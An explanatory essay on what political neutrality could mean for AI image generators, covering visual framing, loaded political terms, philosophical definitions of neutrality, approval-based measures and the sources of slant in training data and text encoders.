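# What neutrality should mean for image generators depicting contested political issues

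## Image generators, visual framing and loaded political terms

An image generator is an AI system that produces a picture from a written request, called a prompt. People use these systems for lesson slides, leaflets, news illustrations and jokes. Some prompts involve contested issues, such as migration, abortion, gun control, climate policy and war, on which large parts of the public disagree because of their values and not only because of facts. A picture of migration has to show particular people in a particular place, which already favours some ways of thinking about the subject over others, whereas a written answer can set out two positions in two sentences. The dispute about neutrality is mostly about what a generator should do by default, when the user has not said which political view the picture should take.

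An image generator given the prompt "a picture about immigration" could show a man, a woman and a girl of about six at the counter of a town office, with a clerk sliding a form towards them and daylight coming in from a window. It could also show some eighty men pressed against a steel mesh fence under a grey sky, too far away for their faces to be made out, with a line of border guards on the near side. Both pictures are honest, since scenes like these happen, quite possibly on the same day in the same country. The prompt favours neither, but few people would expect the same political party to use both in its campaign material.

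The user types a prompt and gets one or more pictures. The generator makes each picture new, rather than looking up an existing photograph, using patterns from the very large collection of captioned images it was trained on. In many products, a language model first expands or alters the prompt (prompt rewriting), and the user may never see the rewritten version. The four words of the example leave nearly everything open, including the number of people, their age and dress, whether they are indoors or outdoors, and how close they appear, but the finished picture fixes all of these details. The same prompt can also return a different picture the next time, so one picture of a crowd at a fence is weak evidence of slant, a systematic resemblance between a generator's pictures and the imagery of one political side. Detecting slant requires many pictures.

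### Framing

Communication researchers call this kind of selection framing, and later work on pictures repeatedly uses the definition from Entman's *Framing* (1993). A communicator who frames a subject selects "some aspects of a perceived reality" and makes them more salient, so as to promote a particular definition of a problem, an account of its cause, a moral judgement or a remedy. Salient information is more noticeable, meaningful or memorable to an audience. Entman's example is the "cold war" frame in American foreign news. Journalists who used it picked out civil wars abroad as the problem, named communist rebels as the cause, condemned atheistic aggression and commended American support for the other side. A frame need not have all four parts, and many sentences in a news story have none.

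The information a frame leaves out can matter as much as the information it includes. Entman illustrates this with an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. The first would save 200 people for certain, and the second offered a one-third chance of saving everyone. Seventy-two percent chose the first. When Kahneman and Tversky described the first programme, equally accurately, as one under which 400 people would die, 22 percent chose it.

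A viewer of the crowd at the fence is likely to see a problem of control, caused by the men and remedied by a stronger fence, while a viewer of the reception desk sees paperwork and perhaps no problem. The pictures may not have these effects on everyone. Entman also warned that finding a frame in a text does not establish that it influenced anyone. What stands out to viewers depends on what they already believe, and someone who thinks borders are cruel may look at the same fence and pity the men behind it.

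Entman placed frames in the communicator, the text, the receiver and the surrounding culture, which supplies a stock of familiar frames. Generated pictures fit this scheme a little awkwardly because a picture frames its subject even when the person who typed the prompt had no frame in mind.

### Why viewers miss the frame in a picture

Visual framing means selecting and arranging what a picture shows in a way that favours one understanding of an issue. It includes the choice of subject, angle and crop, and the choice of one picture over another. Rebich-Hespanha, Rice and colleagues (2015), in *Image Themes and Frames in US Print News Stories about Climate Change*, point out that creators and editors make some of these choices without intending anything by them. They also summarise Messaris and Abraham's (2001) argument about why viewers notice such frames less than they notice slanted wording.

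The argument rests on three properties of pictures. Pictures resemble what they depict, so viewers can recognise a fence without first learning a convention like the word "fence". Photographs are made by light passing through a lens, so viewers take them as a record of something that was there, even if the shot was carefully composed. Pictures also have no grammar for making claims. A picture can show migrants next to disorder, but it can't assert that immigration causes disorder, as a sentence can. Viewers make that connection themselves, so there is no stated claim for them to reject.

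Lam and Lee (2024), in *Analyzing News Frames in Press Photography, Applying Rodriguez and Dimitrova's Four-Level Framework*, recount Messaris and Abraham's point that, in American coverage of race, news organisations had become careful with their words while their pictures continued to link Black Americans with poverty, drugs and street crime.

The property that depends on the lens applies differently to generated pictures, because no camera recorded the scene. A photorealistic generated picture only looks like a trace of a real scene. Viewers who mistake it for a photograph will trust it more than they should, and viewers who know it was generated may discount it. In both cases the picture still resembles its subject and still lacks a grammar, so a "made with AI" label addresses at most one of the three properties.

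Captions can't be relied on to correct pictures either. In *A Methodological Approach for Integrative Framing Analysis of Television News*, Dan (2018) reviews research on television news and reports that when words and pictures conflict, audiences tend to absorb and recall the pictures. Dan's example is coverage of the Islamic State that showed the group's own propaganda footage of cheerful young men on tanks while a voice-over called the group dangerous. In the experiments behind this finding, moving pictures and speech competed for attention. The effect may well be weaker for still pictures, because viewers have time to read the caption.

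### Four levels of visual framing

In 2011 Rodriguez and Dimitrova proposed analyzing a picture's framing on four levels. Lam and Lee explain the scheme and apply it to a press photograph of relief work after a typhoon in Vietnam. The scheme works equally well on the two immigration pictures.

The denotative level is who and what the picture shows. The reception desk picture shows two adults, a child, a clerk and a form. The fence picture shows men, mesh and guards, but no women or children. Accompanying text also belongs to this level, because a caption helps determine what viewers think they are looking at.

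The stylistic level concerns how the picture presents these things. By photographic convention, a close-up suggests intimacy, a medium shot a personal relationship, and a long shot context and public distance. The family appears at medium distance and at eye level, and the crowd in a long shot with no faces. If the photographer had moved in on one man with his fingers through the wire, or photographed the guards from among the men, the picture would contain nearly the same things, but many viewers' sympathies would change. Lam and Lee cite a real example, Borah's 2009 comparison of disaster photographs in two American newspapers. In the *New York Times*, most pictures of grief after Hurricane Katrina were taken from a distance, while those of the Indian Ocean tsunami were taken close up.

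On the connotative level, objects stand for ideas. When a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, *Newsweek* ran a logo that combined a sickle with a missile, which tied the event to communism in general. The form on the counter can stand for lawful entry, and the girl for a future in the new country. Steel mesh and uniforms can stand for a country under siege or one that shuts people out.

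At the ideological level, the analyst asks whose view the picture takes and who is missing from it. The reception desk picture shows immigration as an orderly state and a successful applicant would like to see it. It leaves out applicants who have been refused and residents who complain about rents. The fence picture shows immigration from the position of the border police, with no sign of why the men left home or what will become of their claims. These judgements are much less secure than the inventory, because two people can agree on the number of men in a picture and still disagree about whose interests it serves. Lam and Lee's trial was a close reading of one photograph, so it does not show how often people would disagree.

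The levels can also serve as instructions for making a picture. In *Visual Framing for News Stance Detection via Image Generation*, Lee, Han and Park (2026) had a language model read a news article and write an image specification covering all four levels, which Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Image then used to generate a picture. One article concerned South Korea's labour-friendly "Yellow Envelope" bill. The specification favoured vulnerable workers and included a low camera angle, bright light, a glowing yellow envelope and rusty chains breaking off a subcontracted worker's wrists. It excluded flames and damaged facilities. An employers' association commissioning a picture of the same bill might well have requested flames and damaged facilities and excluded the elements chosen here.

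Lee and colleagues tested whether such pictures would help another model tell if an article supported or opposed its subject. Accuracy was highest, at 74.6 percent, when the image prompt contained only the inventory and the style. It fell to 72.2 percent when they added the symbolic and ideological descriptions. But the concrete instructions improved slightly when the language model wrote out those abstract levels first. The ideology seems to have entered the picture through objects and camera angles, and asking the generator for it directly did not help.

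They also showed short news snippets to 200 Korean readers and asked whether each article was supportive, neutral or opposed. Readers were right 37.8 percent of the time with the specially framed pictures, 30.7 percent with text alone and 28.0 percent with the publisher's own photograph. Random guessing would give about 33 percent, so the specially framed pictures made a modest difference. The study tested whether readers could recognise a stance, not whether they adopted it.

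### Three kinds of loaded term

Some prompts on contested issues use fairly plain words, such as "immigration", but many contain a loaded term, a word or phrase that carries a political judgement as well as a reference. Entman reports William Gamson's observation that a frame can have great social power once it is part of a term such as "affirmative action". When everybody uses the term, a speaker who avoids it risks losing credibility or not being understood. People therefore often type a loaded term without meaning the judgement. A pupil who asks for a picture of "gun control" may know no other name for the topic.

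Loaded terms differ in how much remains to draw once the judgement is gone, and on that basis they fall into three kinds.

Some loaded political terms refer to something visible. "Pro-life march", from the right, and "pro-choice rally", from the left, use flattering adjectives, but both refer to people with placards in a street. Opponents would use other names, but a photograph of either event would look the same whatever it was called. "Illegal alien" and "undocumented immigrant" are borderline cases. Both refer to a person who could be photographed, but the dispute is over legal status, which has no appearance. To show it, a generator has to add a sign such as handcuffs, a desert or a crate of picked fruit.

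Other terms name abstract issues. "Gun control" refers to a body of laws, and "gun rights", the term that opponents of those laws prefer, refers to a legal claim. Neither has a visual form, so the generator has to represent it with an object or scene. It could show a pistol with a padlock through the trigger guard, a mother holding a portrait of her dead son, a form on a shop counter, or a father teaching his daughter to shoot at a range. The image of the mother presents guns as the problem, while the range scene doesn't present a problem at all. A user who typed only "gun control" hasn't chosen either framing.

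The remaining terms contain a verdict. "Tax relief" is the standard example from the right. In an analysis made well known by the linguist George Lakoff, "relief" presupposes an affliction, so the tax becomes a burden and whoever cuts it a rescuer. "Climate justice", from the left, presupposes an injustice with wrongdoers and victims. Without the verdicts, the phrases become "tax cut" and "climate policy", which are abstract issues again. A literal illustration of the original phrases would show the verdict, perhaps as a smiling couple with a smaller tax bill or flooded villagers in front of a refinery. Opponents would want the pictures to show other effects, such as a library closed because of the tax cut or a refinery worker who lost a job because of the climate policy.

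### Image repertoires before AI

Photographers, editors, governments and campaigners had built up stocks of these stand-in pictures long before image generators existed.

According to the Migration Policy Institute's *Visual Portrayals of Migrants as Threats or Victims Are Reductive*, scholars distinguish two dominant kinds of images of irregular migration and asylum. Threat images show large, mostly faceless groups advancing on a border or forcing a fence, and boats overcrowded with men. Pictures of such boats became the symbol of the "invasion" described by nationalist politicians such as Matteo Salvini in Italy and Geert Wilders in the Netherlands. During the 2021 crisis on its border with Belarus, the Polish government released photographs and videos, many from security cameras, of people pushing through fences and throwing objects at guards, and it used these incidents to justify a state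 of emergency. Maps can also present migration as a threat. Those of Frontex, the European Union's border agency, often mark migration routes with heavy red lines that resemble troop movements.

Victim pictures show mothers with babies, people crying in squalid camps, rescues from sinking boats and detained children. The best known are Nilüfer Demir's 2015 photographs of Alan Kurdi's body on a Turkish beach. The two-year-old Syrian boy had drowned when his family tried to cross the Mediterranean. Activists and aid organisations use such pictures to raise money and encourage people to protest.

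The institute uses well-known cases, most of them European, to show that the two repertoires exist and who uses them, but it doesn't measure how common either one is. The crowd at the fence closely fits the threat repertoire. The family at the reception desk fits neither, because nobody in the picture is threatening or suffering. It is closer to the alternatives the institute recommends, such as pictures of migrants cooking, earning money or watching their children play. The institute objects to both threat and victim pictures because the people in them have no agency. If a generator replaced every crowd at a fence with a weeping mother, its pictures would favor the other side, but the people in them would still have no agency.

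Rebich-Hespanha and colleagues studied 350 images from 200 randomly selected articles on climate change, published in 11 American newspapers and magazines between 1969 and 2009. Three coders checked every image for 118 themes, including smokestacks, political figures and melting ice. The researchers then used a clustering procedure to group 103 of the themes by their tendency to appear in the same images, and interpreted each of the 42 resulting groups as a frame. This method is more reliable than one reader's impression of what the pictures have in common, although naming the groups still took judgement.

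*Dominant Visual Frames in Climate Change News Stories* (Rebich-Hespanha and Rice, 2016) describes the 15 most common frames. The most common, government and negotiation, appeared in 34 percent of the images, usually as a photograph of a politician. Scientists at work and charts of emissions or energy use came next, at 21 percent each. Smokestacks appeared in 6 percent of the images and animals under threat from environmental change in 3 percent, though many people would name these pictures first. Ordinary people appeared as victims, as an audience for leaders or as protesters, and hardly ever as people with a say in defining the problem.

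These frames differ in which of Entman's four parts they supply. A smokestack points to a cause, a stranded polar bear shows harm without a culprit, and a wind turbine beside a chart of energy prices shows a remedy and its cost. The sample ends in 2009, so the current stock of images must look different, and the 15 frames classify the pictures by content, not by the politics of the outlets that printed them. They do show that one country's press already illustrated "climate change" with many truthful pictures, each giving a different account of the problem.

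## What neutrality could mean for a picture

The climate photographs in American newspapers were truthful but presented the problem differently, so truthfulness alone isn't enough to determine which picture is neutral. Suppose a user asks for "an illustration of the abortion debate", a request that takes no side. A generator could draw two crowds with placards outside a courthouse, a young woman alone in a clinic waiting room, an ultrasound scan, or a judge's gavel on a desk. Whether any of these is neutral depends on what "neutral" means, and people use the word in at least five ways: equal treatment of requests from each side, content that favours no side, equal effect on viewers, fidelity to the facts, and approval by people on each side.

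### Aim, effect and treatment

Political philosophers have long argued about whether a state can be neutral between its citizens' conceptions of the good, which are their ideas about how to live well. Their distinctions were made for laws and taxes, but they are useful for image generators too, because a developer who sets a default also makes one rule for people who disagree.

In *Liberal Neutrality*, Patten (2012) distinguishes between the intentions behind a policy, the policy itself and its effects. Neutrality of aim forbids any policy whose purpose is to make one conception of the good more or less successful. Neutrality of effects forbids a policy that makes one conception more successful than its rivals, compared with some baseline, unless the state offsets the difference.

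Patten criticizes both. Legislators might establish the majority's church only because they expect it to make the state look more legitimate, without any opinion about its doctrines. An official church clearly violates neutrality, even though their aim is neutral. Neutrality of effects has the opposite problem, because almost nothing satisfies it. Even freedom of speech would count as biased, since basic liberties make it harder for dull and unpopular ways of life to survive.

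Patten's own proposal, neutrality of treatment, requires the state's policies to accommodate rival conceptions equally, whatever happens afterwards. In one of the article's examples, a local authority opens a field to any team sport on the same terms. Softball thrives, while the cricket lovers are too few to organize a match, but the authority has treated both groups equally.

Neutrality of aim is a poor standard for judging an image generator. A developer with no political purpose could still train a system that draws every abortion patient as a weeping teenager, if the captioned photographs in its training data lean that way. Outsiders also can't inspect a company's motives, but they can inspect the pictures its system produces.

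### The abortion request under four definitions

Equal treatment is the nearest equivalent of the shared field. A generator that meets this standard helps with "a poster for a pro-life march" as readily and as well as with "a poster for a pro-choice rally". A tester can count the refusals on each side and compare the quality of the posters. But the standard applies only to pairs of opposing requests, so it doesn't settle what a generator should draw when the user has taken no side. "An illustration of the abortion debate" has no opposite, and a generator that makes excellent posters for both sides could still respond to it with a clinic besieged by furious men.

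A second approach is to judge neutrality by the content of the picture. *Multimodal Political Bias Identification and Neutralization* (Bernard and Pleimling, 2025) proposes a system that scores each image in a political article for bias and replaces biased images with ones that score lower. Lee and colleagues, whose method turns news articles into image specifications, gave their language model only one option for a neutral picture, which was to keep its distance from the conflict and present the issue from a neutral or balanced viewpoint. For abortion, that instruction could lead to quite different pictures, such as the gavel if the model keeps its distance or the two crowds if it aims for balance. The gavel presents abortion as a matter for courts, which a campaigner who considers it a private medical decision would dispute. The crowds present it as a quarrel between activists and leave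 out everyone who has faced the decision. Both pictures are fairly mild, but each implies a view about what kind of problem abortion is.

Neutrality could also mean equal effect on viewers, which sounds more exacting but depends on the baseline chosen. Whether pictures move opinions at all is a separate empirical question, but even with perfect measurements a tester would need to decide whether to compare the picture with no picture, the text alone, or the stock photograph the user would otherwise have chosen. The same illustration might shift opinion to the left of one baseline and to the right of another. *The Impossibility of Political Neutrality* (Iwasa, 2010) recounts the philosopher Joseph Raz's argument that there are always several baselines, that they lead to conflicting judgements, and that there is no rational ground for preferring one.

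Making zero effect the goal faces a more basic objection. In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, Stray (2025) imagines developers who keep training a chatbot until conversations with it no longer shift anyone's voting intentions. Such a system would have learned to stop people from changing their minds, perhaps by hiding important information or lying. Pictures raise the same difficulty. An accurate drawing of a foetus at eight weeks might change a viewer's mind in either direction, so a generator that had to leave opinions unchanged would have to avoid accurate drawings.

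Fidelity to the facts rules out some pictures, such as one that gives an eight-week foetus the size and features of a newborn. A stronger version of the standard requires pictures to match how common things are, so that if most abortions in a country take place at home with pills, most pictures of abortion should show that. But the user asked for a picture of the debate. Most people with an opinion on abortion have probably never carried a placard, so a faithful picture might show two relatives disagreeing over dinner. The result depends on whether the generator matches the frequency of procedures, opinions or public events, and the facts don't determine which it should match. Press photographs don't determine this either, since photographers can only record the events they attend.

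### Approximate neutrality

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, argue partly on philosophical grounds that no AI system can be fully neutral. A commitment to neutrality already affirms values such as tolerance, which some political outlooks reject. Centrism isn't neutral either, because moderate views are also political positions. Doing nothing tends to favour whichever side is already stronger. Iwasa illustrates this with Alan Montefiore's example of a father whose two children each ask for his support in a dispute. If he stays out of it, or helps both equally, the older and stronger child wins. Fisher and colleagues add that nobody can reliably verify neutrality, since consequences are uncertain and intentions are hidden.

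They also give technical reasons. Training data contain human biases, and so do the ratings that developers use to adjust a model. A language model's output is also partly random, so a model that is neutral on average may still give a biased answer. This matters at least as much for image generators, because a thousand pictures of the abortion debate might balance out, but a user may put only one of them on a lesson slide.

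Fisher and colleagues conclude that developers should try to approximate neutrality, and describe eight techniques for doing so. Four apply to a single output, three to a whole system and one to the "ecosystem" of all AI systems in use. They wrote about language models, so the last column of the table extends their scheme to the abortion illustration.

| Level | Technique | What the user would get |
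|---|---|---|
| Output | Refusal | No picture |
| Output | Avoidance | A related picture that sidesteps the dispute, such as the outside of a hospital |
| Output | Reasonable pluralism | A depiction of every reasonable view |
| Output | Output transparency | One picture with a note about the view it favours |
| System | Uniform neutrality | The same kind of picture that any other user would get, whatever their location or history |
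| System | Reflective neutrality | A picture that matches the user's own politics |
| System | System transparency | A picture from a generator with published information about its leanings |
| Ecosystem | Neutrality through diversity | A choice between generators with different leanings |

The techniques conflict. Uniform neutrality gives a conservative and a progressive the same picture, while reflective neutrality deliberately gives them different ones. Fisher and colleagues compare the techniques on usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness and user agency, and find that none does well on all five. Uniform neutrality comes closest, falling short only on agency. But they note that uniform systems may still produce biased outputs, and a generator can give every user the same slanted picture.

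Both papers draw on Raz's *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) but take different lessons from it. Fisher and colleagues quote Raz's remark that neutrality "can be a matter of degree" to support approximation. Iwasa reads Raz as showing that a state can neither achieve neutrality nor come close to it. If Iwasa is right about the baselines, "closer to neutral" has no fixed meaning until somebody specifies how to measure the distance. Fisher and colleagues' five criteria describe the benefits and drawbacks of each technique but don't provide that measure.

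### Maximum equal approval

Stray, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, proposes a definition of neutrality. Stray argues that the purpose of neutrality is to keep an information source trustworthy to people who disagree, so those people should judge whether it is neutral. Under Stray's standard of "maximum equal approval", an AI system should respond to a controversial topic with the answer that as many people as possible on each side would say fairly includes their perspective, with equal approval on every side.

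Applied to pictures, the procedure would start with a question that divides people on the issue, such as whether abortion should be legal. The developer would generate a range of candidate pictures, show them to people on both sides, and record what percentage of each side calls each picture fair. The developer would then discard any picture if another scored higher with one side and at least as high with the other. Economists call the remaining set the Pareto frontier. The neutral picture would be the one in that set with the smallest gap between the two sides' percentages.

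Here are three invented pictures. Picture A shows a woman talking to a kind doctor in a sunlit room. Picture B shows two women of about the same age on courthouse steps, with opposing placards and equally serious faces. Picture C shows a grey gavel in fog.

| Picture | Supporters of legal abortion who call it fair | Opponents who call it fair | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 40% | 40 points |
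| B | 55% | 55% | 0 points |
| C | 20% | 20% | 0 points |

C drops out because both sides prefer B. A and B both stay on the frontier, since supporters prefer A and opponents prefer B. B then wins on the gap.

Both halves of the rule are necessary. If the developer looked only for equality, B and C would tie at a gap of zero, even though most people on both sides accept B and most people on both sides reject C. If the developer looked only at the average approval of the two sides, A would win with 60 percent against B's 55, although most opponents of legal abortion call A unfair. Without B, A would win in spite of its 40-point gap, because C has less approval on both sides and would still drop out. Maximum equal approval therefore never requires the developer to replace a picture with one that both sides like less just to equalize approval.

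The emphasis on equality can still mean losing a lot of approval on one side to gain a little on the other. A fourth picture with scores of 75 and 54 percent would lose to B, although many more supporters and only slightly fewer opponents would approve of it. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) allow for other formulas, such as approval in proportion to the size of each side. They use equality as the starting point because it is a long-standing criterion of fairness, and because people who didn't know which side they would be on would have reason to choose it.

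Their study tested the idea on text, with 7,434 American participants and 20 issues. They took 200 prompts from Reddit posts, many of them politically charged, and collected eight answers to each. Five were the default answers of GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, Grok 4.1 and Llama Maverick. GPT 5.4 also wrote one answer for each side and a balanced answer, which had a short paragraph from each side and a closing sentence about trade-offs and reasonable disagreement. On a scale from 0 to 1, the balanced answers averaged 0.68 with participants on the conservative side of an issue and 0.69 with those on the liberal side. One-sided answers scored about 0.75 with the side they favoured and below 0.5 with the other. The balanced answer was the neutral choice on 60 percent of the issues, and no other type was the neutral choice on more than 15 percent.

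Abortion was one of the hard cases. Conservatives approved of the balanced answer 26 percent less than the answer that took their side, while the average drop across all issues was under 10 percent. Stray and colleagues attribute such large drops to people who object to including the other side at all. One participant who read a balanced answer on school vouchers wrote that "there are not two sides of this coin". Still, every issue, including abortion, had at least one answer that scored above 0.60 with both sides.

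The wording of the survey question also matters. These scores come from agreement with the statement "I approve of this AI response". When participants instead rated whether the answer was fair, the average loss from one-sided to balanced answers was at most 2 percent. People seem able to call an answer fair without liking it much, so developers who want to know about fairness have good reason to ask about it directly. Anyone surveying people about pictures would also have to choose between asking about approval and asking about fairness.

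### What a text can do that a picture can't

The balanced answers relied on things a writer can do easily, such as attributing a claim to someone else with "critics argue", giving each side a paragraph of the same length, and ending by admitting that reasonable people disagree. Text models were already good at this in early 2025, when Fisher and colleagues found that GPT-4o gave several viewpoints in its answers to 99.3 percent of political opinion questions. A picture has no counterpart to "critics argue". If an artist draws a grieving woman outside a clinic, nothing in the drawing marks her as one side's idea of a typical patient. The artist can put her in a thought bubble or on a protester's placard, but then the picture is about the person who thinks of her or carries her image.

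Negation is nearly as difficult. *Can pictures say no or not*, a paper on visual negation and denial, reports that linguists have considered images unsuited to expressing negation, but disputes this based on an analysis and a pilot study of advertisements. The philosopher Leo Groarke has defended a view similar to the paper's with an example from the abortion debate, the crossed-out coat hanger that pro-choice campaigners use as a symbol. According to *OSSA Day 3*, The Non Sequitur's report from an argumentation conference, Paul van den Hoven replied that such images may express refutation rather than negation.

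Whichever of them is right, the example is discouraging for a generator that has to avoid taking sides. To draw "no coat hangers", the artist has to draw a coat hanger, so the viewer sees the thing the picture rejects. The line through it is a convention from road signs and works much like a written word. The result is a protest badge. Qualifications such as "sometimes", "in most cases" and "up to twelve weeks" are even harder to draw, and much of the disagreement over abortion law is about them.

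Champagne and Pietarinen (2019), in *Why Images Cannot be Arguments, But Moving Ones Might*, doubt that a still picture can present an argument. It can make a premise more acceptable, but if it also contains the conclusion, something has to separate the two, or the picture assumes what it was supposed to prove. A text can separate them with the word "therefore". If Champagne and Pietarinen are right, a balanced picture can place one side's evidence next to the other's, but it can't show how either side reasons from it.

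As with the immigration pictures, the artist has to fill in whatever the words leave open. For "a woman considering an abortion", that includes her age, whether she wears a wedding ring, and whether she is frightened, calm or relieved. A calm face fits the view that abortion is ordinary health care, and a tearful one can suggest either regret or hardship. Drawing her from behind or as a silhouette avoids some of these choices. But hiding her face also conveys something, as the faceless crowds in threatening pictures of migration show, and a headless silhouette of a pregnant woman could offend both sides.

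A generator can add words, either on the placards or in a caption. This makes it possible again to attribute or negate a claim, although the picture may still dominate if it conflicts with the caption, as it did in research on television news. Relying on words also partly concedes that the picture cannot be made neutral on its own.

The success of balanced text is only weak evidence that an equally acceptable picture exists. Stray and colleagues expect possible answers to lie close together on the approval scale, because small changes of wording can shift approval slightly towards either side. An answer with high and equal approval from both sides is therefore likely to exist. Pictures can vary just as finely in colour and posture, but the choice of who appears is often all or nothing, and there may be nothing acceptable between a picture with a foetus and one without.

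### Who counts as a side

The example with three pictures assumed two sides. Much work on political bias in AI assumes the same two sides for every issue, American liberals and conservatives. Stray and colleagues instead divided participants issue by issue, using one survey question for each. When they analysed the answers together, the main division did run from liberal to conservative, but opinions on labour unions and the death penalty were only weakly related to it. Many participants took the liberal side on some issues and the conservative side on others. A generator that balanced every picture between imagined Democrats and Republicans would misrepresent these people.

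The fit is worse outside the United States. Sweden, for example, has eight parties in its parliament. In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) gave six language models writing tasks on 107 policy proposals before the Swedish election of September 2026, and compared the texts with each party's position on each proposal. They point out that a model can be fairly neutral on an abstract left-right scale and still use pro-environmental language about climate and tough language about gang violence, both of which an overall average would hide. All six models were closest to the Social Democrats, but the differences between parties were not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Bruinsma and colleagues therefore found no clear preference for a party, and found that the results depended on the issue and task.

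A single issue can also have more than two positions. In Iwasa's example, a policy can take any value on a scale, and one citizen wants −4 while another wants 6. A value of 1 is equally far from both. But if a third citizen wants 1, that value gives her exactly what she wants, and no value is equally far from all three. The state could set the policy at 1,000, which is about equally far from everyone, but nobody wants that. The foggy gavel in picture C is neutral in much the same way.

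People like the third citizen are easy to find in the abortion debate. Stray and colleagues asked whether abortion should be legal in all or most cases, or illegal in all or most cases, which groups a person who would ban every abortion with one who would allow several exceptions. A picture of two angry crowds outside a courthouse shows the ends of the scale and leaves out people who want abortion to be legal up to a certain week and feel uneasy about it after that. To them, picture B could be as one-sided as picture A.

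A generator can't include everybody either, since each added figure makes the others smaller. Stray's research proposal, *Politically Neutral AI* (2025), limits the obligation to views that a significant number of people hold. Stray and colleagues describe a more precise rule, under which a developer who decides on four positions must represent any group that makes up at least a quarter of the population and broadly agrees. The rule applies regardless of the quality of the group's ideas. Patten values neutrality because it gives people a fair chance to live by their own convictions, so the state owes no neutrality to a conception that would deny others the same chance. On that view, even a large group could forfeit its claim. Stray and colleagues make a narrower exception for cases such as imminent incitement to violence.

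Equal approval may also be unfair when one side has much more power, because equal treatment then leaves the imbalance in place. Stray and colleagues reply that less powerful groups are often smaller, so counting the sides equally gives them more weight than their numbers would. They add that openly favouring one side would drive the other away from a shared source of information, and that people disagree about which side has more power. These answers are reasonable for the people surveyed, but they don't help people who appear in the pictures and are not surveyed, such as asylum seekers in a picture of a border. Americans on both sides of the immigration debate might agree that a picture is fair while the migrants in it find it degrading.

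### Contested politics, settled facts

Some questions divide the public even though the evidence has settled them. Fisher and colleagues use "Is climate change caused by human activity?" as an example of a prompt that is hard to sort by fixed rules. Stray and colleagues excluded such questions from their study and chose issues that depend on values. For example, they asked about a carbon tax but not whether the climate is changing. They suspect that maximum equal approval would favour accurate answers anyway, because each side would object to misleading claims from the other, but they leave this for future research.

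People on both sides of an issue could approve of an inaccurate picture if the error flatters one side and the other doesn't notice it. Few viewers know, for example, what a foetus looks like at eight weeks, how large a wind turbine is, or how a particular rifle differs from a military one. A developer would do better to remove inaccurate pictures before surveying people for their approval.

The order matters most when a prompt mixes the two kinds of question, as "climate policy" does. A picture of a shrinking glacier doesn't imply a position on a carbon tax, and the generator doesn't have to balance it with a growing one. A closed coal mine with its former workers and a flooded street with its residents can both be accurate scenes, but choosing which to show is a question about values, so the two sides' approval should count.

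## How a political term becomes a slanted picture

Suppose one user asks an image generator for "a photo of illegal immigrants" and another asks for "a photo of undocumented migrants". Neither prompt describes a scene, so the generator has to supply one. If the first user mostly gets crowds at a fence and the second mostly gets families at an office counter, the slant is an echo, meaning that it comes from the user's wording and reverses with the other side's wording. If both users mostly get crowds at a fence, the generator has a tilt, meaning a slant that remains after a tester has compared both wordings.

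A slant could arise in at least six places. Developers first train the system on captioned pictures and often tune it on people's preferences. When a user enters a prompt, a language model may rewrite it, a text encoder turns the words into numbers, and a sampling procedure turns the numbers into a picture. Filters check the text beforehand and the picture afterwards. Published experiments mostly examine one step at a time, and several of the most informative ones study national or gender stereotypes rather than party politics.

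### Captioned pictures

Image generators learn to turn words into pictures by training on captioned pictures, often hundreds of millions of them. People wrote most web captions for other purposes, such as illustrating a news story, selling a stock photograph or raising money. A news site that uses the phrase "illegal immigrants" may choose photographs of men climbing a fence, while a charity that writes "undocumented migrants" may choose portraits of mothers. A model trained on both sites would learn to associate each phrase with the photographs chosen to accompany it.

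An echo arises this way only if the two sides choose different pictures as well as different words. If both sites captioned the same agency photograph of the fence in their own words, the model would learn the same scene for both phrases. The result might still be a tilt, because news photographers take many pictures of boats and fences and few of a man renewing his work permit. Stock libraries add posed scenes with obvious symbols, such as a passport next to a gavel.

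*Ethology of Latent Spaces* (Boisnard, 2026) proposes that captions can lead a model to associate a picture with politics even if nothing visible in it is political. In one of Boisnard's tests, an OpenAI model sorted artworks from dark to bright and put Joseph Kosuth's neon pieces near the bright end, although the photographs of them are mostly black. Boisnard attributes this to the word "neon" in the training captions. That is plausible, but nobody outside OpenAI can check because the company has not released those captions.

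Filtering training data can reinforce existing associations. LAION-5B, an open collection of 5.85 billion image-caption pairs from the web, includes only pairs that an earlier model scored as a good enough match. A photograph of a family at a counter might score lower for the caption "illegal immigrants" than a photograph of a fence, and be excluded. Some developers, including OpenAI for DALL-E 3, have instead trained largely on model-written captions. Such a caption would probably describe "a group of men beside a metal fence" and omit the political term, which would weaken the link between the term and the scene at this step.

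*Hidden Bias in the Machine* (2025) gives some evidence that a political word can change the picture even when no rewriting model alters the prompt. It used prompts such as "a photo of a communist person" with Stable Diffusion 1.5 (2022) and Flux-1 (2024), which don't rewrite prompts themselves. As many as half of the people pictured for "communist" and "terrorist" were overweight, compared with none for "democrat", and more than 90 percent of the "terrorists" looked Middle Eastern. The experiment doesn't show whether the training pictures, the encoder or the sampler was responsible.

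### The text encoder

The text encoder turns the prompt into vectors, which are lists of numbers. Many generators use a CLIP-type encoder (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training). CLIP has two networks, one for text and one for pictures, and each turns its input into a vector of typically 512 or 768 numbers. Training adjusts the networks until the vectors for a picture and its own caption point in similar directions, while those for a picture and an unrelated caption do not. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular.

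After training, the vector for "illegal immigrants" should lie close to the vectors of pictures that had such captions. The generator receives only the encoder's numbers, not the words, so any difference between "illegal immigrants" and "undocumented migrants" can affect the picture only if those numbers preserve it.

Boisnard tested political associations in three encoders: OpenAI's CLIP; OpenCLIP, whose training data came from LAION; and Google's SigLIP. For each of 301 mostly Western artworks from the fifteenth to the twentieth century, Boisnard measured whether it was closer to the phrase "apolitical neutral" or to "political engaged". In OpenAI's CLIP, one African mask scored 0.152 for the first phrase and 0.124 for the second, so it counted as apolitical. By this measure, 59.4 percent of the artworks counted as politically engaged in SigLIP, 33.3 percent in OpenAI's CLIP and 4 percent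 in OpenCLIP.

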